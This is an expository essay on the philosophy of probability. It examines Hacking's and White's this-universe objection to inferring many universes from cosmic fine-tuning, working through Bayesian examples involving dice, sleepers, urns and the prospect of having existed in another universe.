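# The this-universe objection: do many universes explain why ours permits life?

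## What do Hacking and White say is wrong with inferring many universes?

The this-universe objection, an argument in the philosophy of probability, disputes that we can infer there are probably many universes from the fact that our universe has the conditions life needs. Ian Hacking first made the objection in *The inverse gambler's fallacy* (1987), and in 2000 Roger White gave it the form that most later writers discuss. They argue that other universes would make life more likely to arise somewhere, but no more likely to arise in this universe, and that what we have observed is life in this universe. Ruyant (2024) rejects the objection in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, but says it remains influential.

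### Fine-tuning and the multiverse hypothesis

The best current theories in physics contain about twenty constants, such as the strengths of forces, that physicists have to measure because the theories don't determine them. Fine-tuning is the claim that life would be impossible if some of these constants, or some conditions at the start of the universe, had been slightly different.

Bostrom (2002) opens *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* with a standard example, the speed at which the early universe expanded. In the classical big bang model, a very slightly faster expansion would have pulled matter apart before galaxies could form, leaving an ever-thinner hydrogen gas. With a very slightly slower expansion, the universe would have collapsed soon after it began. Life could not have arisen in either case. The expansion speed may have an ordinary physical explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia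 of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, inflation, a burst of near-exponential growth in the first moments, would have brought the universe close to the required balance whatever its starting point. Bostrom thinks inflation seems to need some fine-tuning of its own. Both sides of the multiverse dispute accept that some instances of fine-tuning are real, so the dispute does not depend on this example.

The multiverse hypothesis (M) is the claim that there are many actual universes, whose constants and initial conditions vary at random. A universe here is a large region of space and time with little or no causal contact with the others. If there are enough universes, some will have life-permitting constants by chance, and observers will find themselves only in those. Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, says that a significant number of scientists and philosophers consider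 fine-tuning evidence for M. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists among them the physicists Leonard Susskind, Brian Greene and Max Tegmark and the philosophers John Leslie and Derek Parfit.

### Evidence that everyone already had

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, however slightly. Evidence can therefore confirm M and still leave M very improbable, if M was improbable enough to begin with. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of M given some evidence equals the prior probability of M, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if M is true and divided by the probability of the evidence overall. So evidence confirms M exactly when the evidence is more likely if M is true than if M is false.

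This test runs into a problem when applied to life, because everybody who considers the question already knows that the universe permits life and so gives that fact a probability of 1. The fact then has probability 1 on every hypothesis not already ruled out, so it cannot favour any of them. Monton (2006), discussing the parallel argument for a designer in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, replies that this reasoning would also exclude good evidence. Astronomers knew how fast Mercury's orbit shifts, 5,600 seconds of arc per century, before Einstein proposed general relativity, yet physicists rightly counted the shift in the theory's favour.

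Monton also gives an example in which the existence of life is evidence. Suppose God reveals that he drew a whole number from 1 to 20 to decide whether to make a life-permitting universe and which ball to put in a closed box. On 1 to 9 he made a lifeless universe and put in a black ball, and on 10 a lifeless universe and a white ball. On 11 to 19 he made a life-permitting universe and put in a white ball, and on 20 a life-permitting universe and a black ball. Ten of the twenty numbers lead to a white ball, so without the fact of life the probability of white is 0.5. But the universe does permit life, so the number was 11 or higher. Nine of those ten numbers lead to a white ball, so the probability should be 0.9, even though nobody in the story has just discovered that life exists.

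The usual remedy is to start from the probabilities of an imaginary reasoner who does not yet take life for granted, and so does not assume even that she exists. Philosophers call these probabilities ur-priors. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, use them to explain what they and White mean by confirmation. On their account, ur-priors measure how far one proposition supports another, and need not match what anyone ever believed. Monton admits that it is often unclear what the values should be once someone has to suspend belief in her own existence. The philosopher Cory Juhl suspects that nobody can justify a respectable prior for M without drawing on facts that already presuppose life, and so counting the same evidence twice. Juhl's worry is about how probable M is in the end, whereas Hacking and White are concerned with whether life in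 our universe raises that probability at all.

### Hacking's gambler

A gambler walks into a room as someone is about to roll a pair of dice. An onlooker asks him whether he thinks this is the first roll of the evening or there have been many. The gambler asks to see the roll before answering. The dice show a double six, and he concludes from this that there have probably been quite a few rolls.

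A gambler who sees a double six has no reason to infer that many throws came before it, because the chance of a double six with fair dice is 1 in 36 whether this throw is the first of the night or the five-hundredth. Hacking traces the error to what the gambler has learned, which in the passage that Isaacs and colleagues reproduce is that "double-six occurred at this throw". A woman in the corridor who hears only that a double six came up at some point in the evening does have some reason to think the game has been going on for a while, because the probability of that is 1 in 36 with a single roll but slightly more than one half with twenty-five. Hacking called the gambler's mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy because it reverses the familiar one, in which a gambler infers from a long run without a double six that one is due.

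Hacking's real subject was an exchange between believers in a designer and their opponents. As van Brakel (1988) summarises it in *Is Our Universe a Mere Fluke?*, one side holds that so unusual a world must have had a maker. The other replies that unusual things happen by chance, and makes this easier to accept by supposing a vast number of chances, one of which was bound to produce a world like ours. Hacking thought this supposition repeated the gambler's mistake. He had in mind a cosmology associated with the physicist John Wheeler, in which each universe begins in a big bang, collapses and rebounds into the next, with the constants reset at random each time. If our universe is one cycle in such a series, its constants were set by its own random reset, and the earlier cycles did nothing to make them more likely to permit life.

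Three critics soon replied independently that the gambler could have seen any roll, whereas nobody can observe a lifeless universe. White's argument does not depend on the casino example, and he maintains that this reply does not refute it.

### White's argument step by step

White replaces the dice with a simple model in which a universe can have any of n equally likely configurations of constants and initial conditions, and only one of them, T₁, permits life. He uses α as a proper name for our universe. (He later regretted relying on a proper name, but not the argument itself.) White then distinguishes the evidence E, that α permits life, from the weaker evidence E′, that at least one universe permits life.

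Take E′ first. A single universe fails to permit life with probability 1 − 1/n. If there are k universes and their configurations are independent of one another, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − 1/n)^k, so

P(E′) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^k.

The probability of E′ grows with k. If n is one million, E′ has a probability of one in a million with a single universe and about 0.95 with three million universes. By Bayes' theorem, E′ would therefore strongly confirm M. Someone who initially gave M one chance in a thousand and then learned only E′ should become about 99.9 per cent sure of M.

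E behaves differently. A random process fixed α's configuration, and it had a chance of 1/n of landing on T₁. Whatever happened in the other universes had no influence on it; they are, in White's words, "like independent rolls of a die". Hence

P(E|M) = P(E|not-M) = 1/n.

If n is one million, the probability that α permits life is one in a million, whether α is the only universe or one of three million. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true doesn't change the probability of that hypothesis, so P(M|E) = P(M). Someone who gave M a probability of one in a thousand before considering E should still give it the same probability afterward.

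The equal probabilities only simplify the arithmetic. The result holds for any fixed chance of T₁, provided that this chance is the same with and without the other universes. Two other assumptions matter more. The first is independence. Bostrom points out that many proposed multiverses violate it because their universes have a common origin, but Isaacs and colleagues, who also oppose White, allow independence in their own model. The second, which Ruyant makes explicit, is that α's existence is part of the background. White takes it for granted that this universe exists on either hypothesis and considers only how its constants came out.

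### Falling back on the weaker evidence

An obvious reply is that we can use E′ as evidence for M. E entails E′, so anyone who knows that α permits life also knows that some universe does, and E′ strongly confirms M.

White answers with an example in which he feels sick and someone suggests that this is because Adam got drunk last night. White objects that Adam's drinking would not make White ill. The other person agrees, but replies that it would make it more likely that someone in the room feels sick, and someone does. Suppose there are ten people in the room, each with a 1 per cent chance of waking up ill, except that Adam would certainly be ill if he got drunk. The probability that someone in the room feels sick is then about 10 per cent if Adam stayed sober and 100 per cent if he got drunk, so for anyone who knows nothing more, a sick person in the room is decent evidence that Adam got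 drunk. But White also knows that he himself is sick, and because the probability of that is 1 per cent whether or not Adam got drunk, it gives him no evidence about Adam.

Hacking had used a similar case. John, an excellent swimmer, drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane rages over the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that he drowned in Lake Ontario or the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane would explain that well, but it is absurd to use it to explain how he drowned in Lake Ontario.

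Under the requirement of total evidence, the principle behind both cases, a reasoner must use the strongest evidence she has and may not replace it with a weaker consequence that happens to suit a hypothesis. In White's model, with n at one million and k at three million, learning E′ multiplies the odds on M by about 950,000. Now add that the life-permitting universe is α. If α is the only universe, this was certain once E′ was known. If α is one of three million, it had a probability of only about 1 in 950,000. The odds on M therefore fall back to where they started, and the evidence favors M only if the reasoner leaves out the fact about α.

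Few have disputed this part of White's case. Isaacs and colleagues quote the passage about Adam and call it correct, though they argue that the specific evidence does confirm M. Ruyant also accepts the requirement in principle, but adds that in practice people ignore nearly all the detail they have, usually without harm, so the useful question is when a detail can safely be ignored. In Bayesian terms, it can be ignored when it is equally probable on the rival hypotheses, given the remaining evidence. The colour of the gambler's dice meets this condition, but on White's figures the identity of the life-permitting universe does not. Most of his opponents dispute those figures rather than the requirement. Peter Epstein, however, argued in 2017 that the requirement should be set aside in cases like this. Paul Draper defended it against him in 2020, as did Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober.

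### Hacking's exception

Hacking thought that his objection applied to only some multiverses. He contrasted Wheeler's series with an ensemble that he attributed to the physicist Brandon Carter, in which all possible universes exist. He held that the explanation works for this ensemble. Ours is a possible universe and all possible universes exist, so ours exists. The only universes anyone could observe are orderly ones that support life. "Everything in this reasoning is deductive", he wrote, and none of it depends on chance.

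Few have agreed with him. Van Brakel imagines a deity who makes universes by drawing coloured balls from an urn one at a time, and who later draws from many urns at once to save time. The first method yields a Wheeler series and the second a set of coexisting universes, but our universe is the same kind of chance outcome in both. Bostrom points out that the longer Wheeler's series is, the closer the probability that some cycle produces a universe like ours gets to 1. If the series is infinite and the chance in each cycle is fixed, the probability is 1. It is hard to see why an explanation should fail completely when the probability is 0.999 but succeed perfectly when it is 1.

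White drops the exception too, with good reason. In his model, an ensemble that contains every configuration guarantees E′, but α's chance of having received T₁ is still 1/n, so Carter's universes don't raise the probability of E any more than Wheeler's do. Hacking could answer that our universe's constants are part of what makes it the universe it is, so the Carter ensemble guarantees that it exists. But then a long Wheeler series would also make our universe's existence more probable, and the objection to Wheeler would fail. Bostrom suspects that Hacking is alone in accepting the inference for one kind of multiverse and rejecting it for the other. Without the exception, the objection also applies to the multiverse that many cosmologists now favour, in which inflation never stops and keeps producing new universes.

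## Can limits on what we observe, or reduced surprise, rescue the inference?

John Leslie, P. J. McGrath and Whitaker all objected to Hacking's casino example in 1988. They pointed out that no one can observe a lifeless universe. Whether this answers Hacking depends on how the method of collecting evidence affects what the evidence supports.

### Eddington's net

The standard illustration comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). An ichthyologist casts a net, examines the catch and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. When an onlooker objects that the net can't hold anything smaller, the ichthyologist replies that "what my net can't catch isn't fish" (the passage is reproduced in MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive). Eddington was writing about physics, and his net stood for our senses and intellect, but later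 writers have taken a simpler lesson about sampling from the story. A catch of large fish is good evidence that there are few small ones if the net could have caught fish of any size, but hardly any evidence if small fish swim through it.

An observation selection effect is a limit on what we observe that arises because an observer must exist to observe anything. Bostrom's example in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* is the evolution of intelligent life on Earth. However rarely intelligent life evolves, anyone who asks how common it is will trace their origin to a planet where it did. Our own case therefore cannot tell us whether it evolves on most planets like ours or very few, provided that it would have evolved somewhere either way. Our existence would count against the hypothesis that intelligent life is so rare that it would probably have evolved nowhere.

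In *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, Bradley (2009) uses an urn example to show that a selection effect can also strengthen an inference. A fair coin decides whether the urn gets one ball (heads) or two (tails), and further fair tosses decide whether each ball is big or small. A small ball then comes out. If the hole is wide enough for any ball, the chance that the ball is small is 1/2 however many balls the urn holds, so seeing a small ball is no evidence about the coin. If the hole lets only small balls through, a small ball comes out whenever the urn contains at least one small ball, and the chance of that is 1/2 with one ball and 3/4 with two. Seeing a small ball then raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 3/5. The ball looks the same in both cases, so Bradley concludes that the total evidence has to include how the ball got out.

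### McGrath's sleeper and White's

A small change to Hacking's story adds a selection effect. In the version in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, the gambler knows that he has to wait outside until someone rolls a double six. When the door opens, he has good reason to think there have been many rolls. If the players keep rolling until a double six comes up, the chance that the first roll let him in is only 1 in 36, and the chance that it took 25 rolls or more is slightly better than even.

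McGrath gave a similar example in *The inverse gambler's fallacy and cosmology* (1988). In Goff's retelling, Jane takes a nap while an unknown number of players prepare to roll a pair of dice once each, all at the same time. They will wake her if at least one rolls a double six and otherwise let her sleep. She wakes and infers that there were several players.

Suppose Jane began by thinking it equally likely that there was one player or 25. As with the rolls in Hacking's casino, the chance of at least one double six is 1/36, or about 0.028, with one player and about 0.51 with 25. By Bayes' theorem,

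P(25 players | Jane wakes) = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.028) ≈ 0.95.

So she should now be about 95 per cent sure that there were 25 players.

Bradley thinks this case shows that Hacking was wrong to blame the gambler's mistake on how specific his evidence is. Jane could name the roll she sees on waking and describe her evidence just as specifically, and her inference would still be sound. According to Bradley, the gambler in the casino learns nothing about earlier rolls because he would have seen this roll whatever its result.

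White accepts Jane's inference but thinks that her situation differs from ours. In his version there is an unknown number of sleepers, each with a partner who rolls the dice once. Partners who roll a double six wake their own sleeper and nobody else's. Jane wakes up. If she was the only sleeper, the chance of this was 1/36. If there were 24 others, it was still 1/36, because their partners could not have woken her. Hence

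P(25 sleepers | Jane wakes) = 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.028) = 0.5,

which is where she started.

In both versions Jane cannot observe a failure, because she would sleep through it. White's version therefore has the feature that the 1988 critics found missing from Hacking's casino, yet Jane's waking there is no evidence of other sleepers. White traces the difference to what he calls a converse selection effect. The ordinary selection effect holds for both Janes, because neither could be awake unless someone had rolled a double six. The converse effect holds only for McGrath's Jane, who can also be sure that she will wake if anyone rolls a double six.

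For universes, the ordinary effect is that if we exist, some universe permits life. Nobody disputes this. The converse effect is that if some universe permits life, we will be there to observe it. The argument for M doesn't require that guarantee. On Bradley's formulation, it is enough that other universes would make our existence more likely. But White denies that there is any such link, and without one, pointing out that nobody could have seen a lifeless universe does not answer Hacking.

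Several people have complained to Goff that the sleeper is a poor model for us because she exists before anyone rolls the dice. Goff therefore offers another Jane, who was conceived by IVF and discovers that the doctor rolled dice beforehand and would have fertilised the egg only on a double six. This Jane owes her existence to the roll, but she would still be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had been rolling dice over other eggs. She could infer many rolls if her doctor might have kept trying with the same egg, but Goff replies that this would correspond to our universe having had many attempts at its constants, which M does not propose. The example answers the complaint, but it still assumes that Jane's egg was in the laboratory whether or not other doctors were rolling dice, just as White assumes that α exists whether or not M is true.

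### Improbable events and surprising ones

Leslie also argued that a theory can gain support by making an observation less surprising, and that M does this for fine-tuning. An improbable event need not be surprising in this sense. If someone wins a lottery with a billion tickets, people aren't surprised, because somebody had to win. But if someone wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, people suspect fraud, although the probability is also one in a billion.

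The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould treated fine-tuning like a single lottery. Something had to happen, he wrote, and any outcome would look amazing if we considered how unlikely it was. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen called this kind of reasoning "one of the most annoyingly obtuse arguments in the history of philosophy". He imagines that you must draw a straw from a bundle of 1,048,576, all of different lengths. Unless you draw the shortest, someone will kill you before you can see which straw you drew. You survive and find that you are holding the shortest straw. Van Inwagen thinks you should conclude that an unknown benefactor rigged the draw.

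The arithmetic supports him as long as rigging was not too far-fetched. If you gave rigging one chance in 10,000 beforehand, and a benefactor would have made sure that you survived, you should now be about 99 per cent confident of rigging. It makes no difference that you could not have observed yourself losing. Elliott Sober disagrees, holding that the survivor of a firing squad gets no evidence that the marksmen meant to miss. Bradley finds this highly implausible. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, answers Sober differently. He takes the evidence to be the discovery that only a narrow range of constants permits life. Physicists could have discovered that a wide range permits it, even though they could not have found that our own constants rule it out.

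Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson raised another objection to the straw analogy. You were alive before the draw and could have thought about surviving it, whereas nobody could have picked out life as a special outcome before there was any life. In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, Bostrom tests whether this matters by imagining an otherwise lifeless universe in which a machine draws a straw at random. If it draws the shortest, it wakes a woman who has been unconscious since the beginning of time. Bostrom thinks she should also find the result surprising, although he admits that this is less obvious than in van Inwagen's case.

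But even if van Inwagen is right, the straw example supports the hypothesis that someone rigged *your* draw. Your survival would be no evidence that a million strangers had drawn from bundles of their own, because their draws could not have improved your chances. The example therefore supports a designer more than it supports many universes.

### A shot in the dark

Leslie gave an example that applies more directly to M. You are alone in a forest, with no enemies that you know of, when a distant gun goes off and the bullet hits you. This is surprising, but it would be less so if you were in a large crowd, because the bullet was bound to hit someone and you were as likely a victim as anyone else. Leslie thought that fine-tuning is likewise less surprising if there are many universes.

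White agrees about the surprise, but thinks the story undermines Leslie's argument. Suppose the bullet hits you in pitch darkness, when you have no idea whether you are alone. White thinks being hit gives you no reason to believe other people are around you.

White uses Paul Horwich's 1982 account of surprise to explain how a crowd could make the bullet unsurprising even though the bullet is no evidence of a crowd. On this account, an improbable event is surprising if it casts serious doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. Ten fives in a row are surprising because they make us doubt that the die is fair, whereas an equally improbable jumbled sequence does not. When you are alone, the bullet casts doubt on your belief that nobody meant any harm. In a crowd, a malicious gunman could have shot anyone, so malice no longer explains why he hit you.

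Suppose a stray bullet has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting you, and that before the shot you thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the gunman wanted to shoot somebody. If you are alone, such a gunman will certainly pick you, so the hit should raise your confidence in malice from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. If you are one of 1,000 people, his chance of picking you is one in 1,000, the same as a stray bullet's chance of hitting you, so your confidence should stay at 1 per cent. The crowd makes the hit less surprising, but on these figures the hit is about eleven times more probable if you are alone, so it counts against a crowd.

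If the shooter has no malice, being hit is not evidence for or against a crowd, as a bet on a paintball game shows. You stand in the dark on one of 1,000 squares. A fair coin toss determined whether you are alone or 999 other people are on the other squares. A machine picks a square at random, fires one paintball at it and hits you. Someone offers you a bet that you are in a crowd.

Over 200,000 rounds, you would be alone about 100,000 times and in a crowd about as often. The machine would hit you about 100 times in each group. If you bet £10 on a crowd at even odds after every hit, you would win 100 bets, lose 100 and break even. If a hit were evidence of a crowd, you ought to accept somewhat worse odds, but if you risked £20 each time to win £10, you would lose £1,000. An onlooker who only heard someone yelp, like the woman in Hacking's corridor, could bet on a crowd with great confidence,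 since about 100,000 yelps would come from rounds with a crowd and only about 100 from rounds when you were alone.

Your own bet comes out even only because you are on the field whichever way the coin lands. An opponent who doubts that α would exist whichever hypothesis is true can therefore reject the comparison, but that doubt concerns what we should take for granted, not surprise.

### Why surprise adds nothing

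*Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* (Baras 2019) points out that philosophers have drawn two accounts of surprise from Horwich's text. White uses the first, on which a surprising event undermines our background beliefs. Horwich told Baras that this was his official view. Leslie and van Inwagen use the second, on which an event needs explaining if some available hypothesis would explain it well. An event can be surprising on the first account but not on the second. In one of Baras's examples, an event lowers the probability of the background belief from 0.9 to 0.5, although the only alternative gives the event a probability of 0.005.

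Bostrom thinks that fine-tuning supports M, but he argues in *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology* that surprise cannot be the reason. He begins with a problem for his own side. If fine-tuning supported M because M makes α more likely to exist, and so more likely to exist with life-permitting constants, then a universe containing only chaotic light would be equally good evidence for M, which seems wrong. The argument therefore has to give life some special role, and the appeal to surprise is an attempt to do that.

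Bostrom turns Horwich's account of surprise into four conditions. An event is surprising if it was very improbable, if it greatly reduces the probability that chance alone was at work, if some alternative hypothesis K would make it almost certain, and if K was improbable beforehand but not too improbable. If K is the hypothesis that there are a great many varied universes, and K makes it almost certain that α permits life, then the evidence E can meet all four conditions.

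But someone could make the same assumptions about a universe that contains only a particular pattern of radiation. That pattern is also very improbable, and if K made it almost certain that α had this pattern, the pattern would be surprising too. Every possible universe would then be equally surprising. To avoid this result, a defender of M has to hold that K makes life in α almost certain but doesn't do the same for the radiation. Bostrom allows that this may be correct, but it needs an argument, and it would be circular for that argument to assume that life is surprising and radiation is not.

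If K makes E almost certain and chance alone makes E very improbable, then by Bayes' theorem E strongly confirms K, whether or not anybody is surprised. But White denies that any multiverse makes E more probable, and appealing to surprise cannot settle whether he is right.

Baras notes that Bostrom slightly misquotes Horwich, and the misquoted version requires a good alternative explanation. The criticism also applies to Horwich's official version. Fine-tuning can make chance less probable only if fine-tuning is more likely on some alternative, so a defender of M still has to show that it is more likely on M.

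The feeling of surprise is also not a reliable sign that there is something to explain. George Schlesinger imagined a tornado that touches down in three places and destroys three houses, which turn out to be the only buildings that one man owned. The news would astonish us, although we can think of no neat explanation. Schlesinger took this as an objection to Horwich, and Harker makes a related one in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012). Baras replies that they have confused the feeling with a reason to reject chance. Someone who knew for certain that a die was fair would be amazed to see ten fives in a row, but would have no reason to look for a hidden cause.

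Baras later went further in his 2022 book *Calling for Explanation*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book concludes that philosophers should give up the idea that some facts are striking and so call for a special kind of explanation. Fumagalli defends the idea for fine-tuning, arguing that fine-tuning is much more probable on the alternatives to pure chance than on chance itself. These alternatives include future physical theories that might account for the constants, a cosmic designer and M, and Fumagalli does not choose between them. As a group they could make E much more probable even if M contributed nothing. Suppose M and a designer were the only alternatives and equally likely at the start, and that a designer would make E certain while M left it at one in a million. Together they would give E a probability of about one half, but all the support would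 go to the designer.

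## Could we have found ourselves in a different universe?

White denies that other universes would have given us more chances to exist. Kenny Boyce's manuscript *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* explains why this denial became more important to White over time. In 2003 White stopped relying on α as a name for our universe and asked instead whether a person is more likely to make a given observation if there are many universes. If you might have existed in any of several universes, the answer could well be yes.

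### Other folks

Suppose α had turned out lifeless and some other universe, β, had received the life-permitting configuration T₁. We are products of the big bang that produced α, and White sees no reason to think we would have existed in β instead, even if β were exactly as α is now, down to human beings indistinguishable from us. A large enough multiverse may well contain several universes like that, but, as White puts it, "we do not inhabit those universes, other folks do". We cannot live in all of them, so a universe is not ours merely because it is just like α.

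White allows that things would be different if we had been "disembodied spirits waiting for a big bang" to produce a universe that could accommodate us, because any life-permitting universe would then have been enough. In McGrath's example, the players' agreement to wake the sleeper connects the number of rolls with her waking. White thinks M's defenders need something like the waiting spirits to connect the number of universes with our existence in the same way, but he finds no such connection.

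One could go further and say that we could not have existed anywhere else. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people could not have had different origins. Someone who grew from a different sperm and egg would not have been you, however similar they were. Such claims affect probabilities. In an example of Goff's, if he assumes that nobody could have had different parents, and knows who his own are, he must assign zero probability to being Elizabeth II's child. If people also could not have originated in a different universe, you had no chance of existing in β.

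Bradley finds this extension of Kripke's view implausible and notes that White does not endorse it. White does not need it either. He can admit that we might have existed in β, so long as we have no reason to think that β's existence would make ours more likely.

### Is the possibility enough?

Bradley thinks White cannot admit even that much. Your existence, he says, might require a planet with water and creatures with a certain history and culture, the particular matter in your brain, or some property that nobody can analyse further. Whatever it requires, he sees no reason why it could not have occurred in another universe. The chance of its occurring in any one universe is tiny, but each additional universe raises the chance that it occurs somewhere, and nobody has to arrange this as the players do for the sleeper.

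Bradley also thinks White's duplicates are irrelevant. A defender of M has to say only that the conditions for our existence might have occurred somewhere other than α, not that every universe like α would contain us. Given that we live in α, we don't live in a duplicate of it, but this doesn't mean we couldn't have existed elsewhere. Similarly, if the players agree to wake the sleeper only once and a particular roll woke her, then no other roll did, but another could have.

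Manson and Thrush (2003), in *Fine‐Tuning, Multiple Universes, and the “This Universe” Objection*, had already argued that Kripke's view of people doesn't confine us to α. Even if you could only have had your actual parents, perhaps they could have lived in another universe, and so could their parents. The question then becomes whether the matter that formed the first living things could have been in another universe. The atoms in our bodies also came from α's big bang, and if universes have no causal contact, it is hard to say what would make an atom in β the same atom as one in α. Manson and Thrush's other suggestion avoids this problem. They say that some dualists, who believe that minds are distinct from bodies, would happily accept the story about spirits that White considers bizarre.

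In *Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'*, Juhl (2005) agrees with Hacking that the gambler commits a fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it too. Like Bradley, he sees no good reason to rule out that we could have existed in a different universe.

In 2006, Graham Oppy compared us to people who read about a lottery winner in a newspaper. If few people had bought tickets, readers would probably never have learned of a winner, so the report is evidence that many people did. Goff replies that the newspaper would have printed the name of whoever won. The readers were therefore guaranteed to learn of any winner, and White thinks we lack that kind of guarantee.

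### One urn or two

Bradley compares our situation to his urn with the small hole, where seeing a small ball raised the probability of a second ball from 50 to 60 per cent. The balls stand for universes, and the small ones for universes that permit life.

The mathematical physicist Landsman (2015), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, thinks that the urns should stand for the universes. If Bradley's coin lands heads, there is one urn with one ball in it. If it lands tails, there are two urns with one ball each. Friederich (2018), in *Reconsidering the Inverse Gambler's Fallacy Charge Against the Fine-Tuning Argument*, fills in the details. The observer can watch only one particular urn, and only a small ball can come out of it. The chance of seeing a small ball is then 1/2 however the coin landed, so

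P(tails | small ball) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The observer could not have seen a large ball, yet seeing a small one is no evidence of a second urn.

Landsman makes the same complaint about a comparison by the astronomer Martin Rees, who said that nobody is surprised when a shop with a large stock has a suit that fits. According to Landsman, we need to explain why one particular suit fits, namely the one the customer happens to be standing in front of. A larger stock doesn't make that suit more likely to fit.

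Bradley's example and Landsman's have the same coin, the same sizes of ball and the same bias towards small balls. The only difference that matters is whether a second ball could have reached the observer. Suppose we alter Landsman's example so that, when the observer's own urn releases nothing, an assistant always brings over any small ball from the other urn. The chance of seeing a small ball with two urns rises to 0.75, and the probability of tails is then 60 per cent, as in Bradley's example. If the assistant brings the ball only one time in ten, the chance of seeing a small ball is 0.525 with two urns and 0.5 with one, so the probability of tails rises from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

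So Bradley is right that any chance of our existing elsewhere would give M some support, provided that the chance of our existing in α stays the same. But the urn examples can't establish that there is such a chance. As Friederich points out, we can't tell which example fits our case unless we already know whether it is rational to reason as if we could have lived in a different universe.

### Would the support come from fine-tuning?

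White raised a further difficulty in 2003, and Goff uses it against Bradley. Even if we could have existed in another universe, our existence might support the many-universes hypothesis (M) just as well without fine-tuning.

Suppose one universe in a million permits life, and a life-permitting universe has one chance in a billion of containing you. With a single universe, the chance that you exist is one in 10¹⁵. With a thousand universes it is about a thousand times greater, so your existence multiplies the odds of a thousand universes, as against one, by about a thousand. Now suppose there is no fine-tuning and every universe permits life. The chance that you exist is one in a billion with a single universe and about one in a million with a thousand. The ratio is again about a thousand, so fine-tuning adds nothing to the evidence your existence gives for many universes.

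Fine-tuning adds nothing here because you would very probably not exist even if there were life somewhere. McGrath's sleeper differs because any double six is sure to wake her. If every roll were a double six, she could infer nothing about the number of players from waking, so her inference does depend on double sixes being rare.

A defender of M could strengthen her case by supposing that there are so many universes that you would almost certainly exist in one of them. On the figures above, your existence would then favour M over a single universe by a factor of 10¹⁵ with fine-tuning and 10⁹ without it. Fine-tuning would therefore contribute a factor of 10⁶.

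Goff thinks that no finite number of universes could achieve this, because a universe might have contained any of infinitely many possible people. He puts your chance of existing at one over infinity, whether there is one universe or a trillion, and concludes that M does not raise it. Other philosophers have made a similar objection about the constants, which might have had infinitely many values. Goff notes that one can answer that objection by considering only the range of values that physicists can assess, but he sees no comparable way to limit the possible people.

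His conclusion that M leaves your chance unchanged is doubtful. If the number of possible people is finite but enormous, a thousand universes give you about a thousand times the chance that one does, however enormous that number is. Writing both chances as one over infinity hides the ratio. But when possible people greatly outnumber universes, fine-tuning again adds nothing, so Goff's objection still counts against Bradley's argument as an argument from fine-tuning. A multiverse with infinitely many universes might escape the objection, though White would say that anyone exactly like you in another universe is still someone else.

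### Friederich's planet

Friederich looked for a case more like our own than urns and dice, and chose Earth. It would have no life if its size, its distance from the Sun or its supply of certain elements had been significantly different. Few people find this deeply mysterious, because there are vast numbers of planets, some were likely to be suitable, and we could not have found ourselves on an unsuitable one.

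But suppose we had never detected another planet, perhaps because thick cloud always covered the sky. Would Earth's suitability for life then have been evidence that other planets existed? Manson and Thrush thought it obviously wrong to complain that other planets fail to explain why *this* planet is suitable. Friederich thinks someone could make that complaint consistently. On this view, Earth was lucky, other planets did nothing to make it habitable, and people under the cloud who inferred that there were many planets would be committing the inverse gambler's fallacy.

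He thinks the question seems easy only because astronomers have found the other planets by independent means. Someone who calls Earth lucky and someone who appeals to a selection effect agree that there are many planets and that most are unsuitable for life. They can also agree that it would be pointless to look for a law of physics that makes planets in general habitable, or for a designer who made Earth habitable. Scientific practice doesn't require them to settle their disagreement.

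The example of our ancestors gives the same result. Every one of them over the past 500 million years survived long enough to reproduce, against enormous odds. Natural selection explains why organisms are generally well adapted, but not why none of *our* ancestors died young. We can reply that we picked them out as our ancestors, which guarantees that they reproduced, or that they were lucky. Biologists don't need to choose between these replies, because they already know that many of our ancestors' siblings and cousins did worse.

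Friederich concludes that established standards of rationality may not determine whether the inference from fine-tuning to a multiverse is fallacious. Independent evidence of other universes, such as traces of one having collided with ours, would make the question much less pressing, but he expects such evidence to be very hard to get.

He is right that the discovery of other planets doesn't vindicate the people under the cloud. Hacking's gambler might also turn out to be right that there had been many rolls. But two consistent answers need not be equally reasonable. The disagreement is narrower than Friederich's conclusion may suggest, because both sides accept the same calculations for Bradley's urn and Landsman's. They disagree about whether we had any chance of existing in another universe, and the examples of the planet and the ancestors don't settle that.

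### Could our universe have had different constants?

White also assumes that α could have existed with different constants. Rodney Holder objected in 2002 that T₁ is part of what makes α the universe it is, and that any universe with T₁ would be α. More universes make it more likely that one of them has T₁, so on Holder's view they also make α more likely to exist. Manson and Thrush pointed out that Hacking and White had given no argument against this view, though Manson and Thrush did not claim that it is correct.

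Goff tries to supply one from physics. In eternal inflation, space as a whole never stops inflating, but inflation ends in some regions, and each becomes a separate "bubble universe". This alone would not explain fine-tuning, because every bubble might have the same constants. Physicists who want the constants to vary add string theory, in which the constants depend on the shape of tiny curled-up dimensions, with about 10⁵⁰⁰ shapes possible. If the high energies during inflation shape these dimensions at random, different bubbles will have different constants.

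Goff argues that in this theory our universe is most plausibly the region of space that stopped inflating to form it. That region existed before it had its present constants. A random process gave it constants that permit life but could easily have given it others, and what happened in other regions did not affect the result. The region corresponds to the egg in Goff's example of Jane, whose doctor rolled dice and would have fertilised the egg only on a double six. Other doctors' rolls did not improve her chances.

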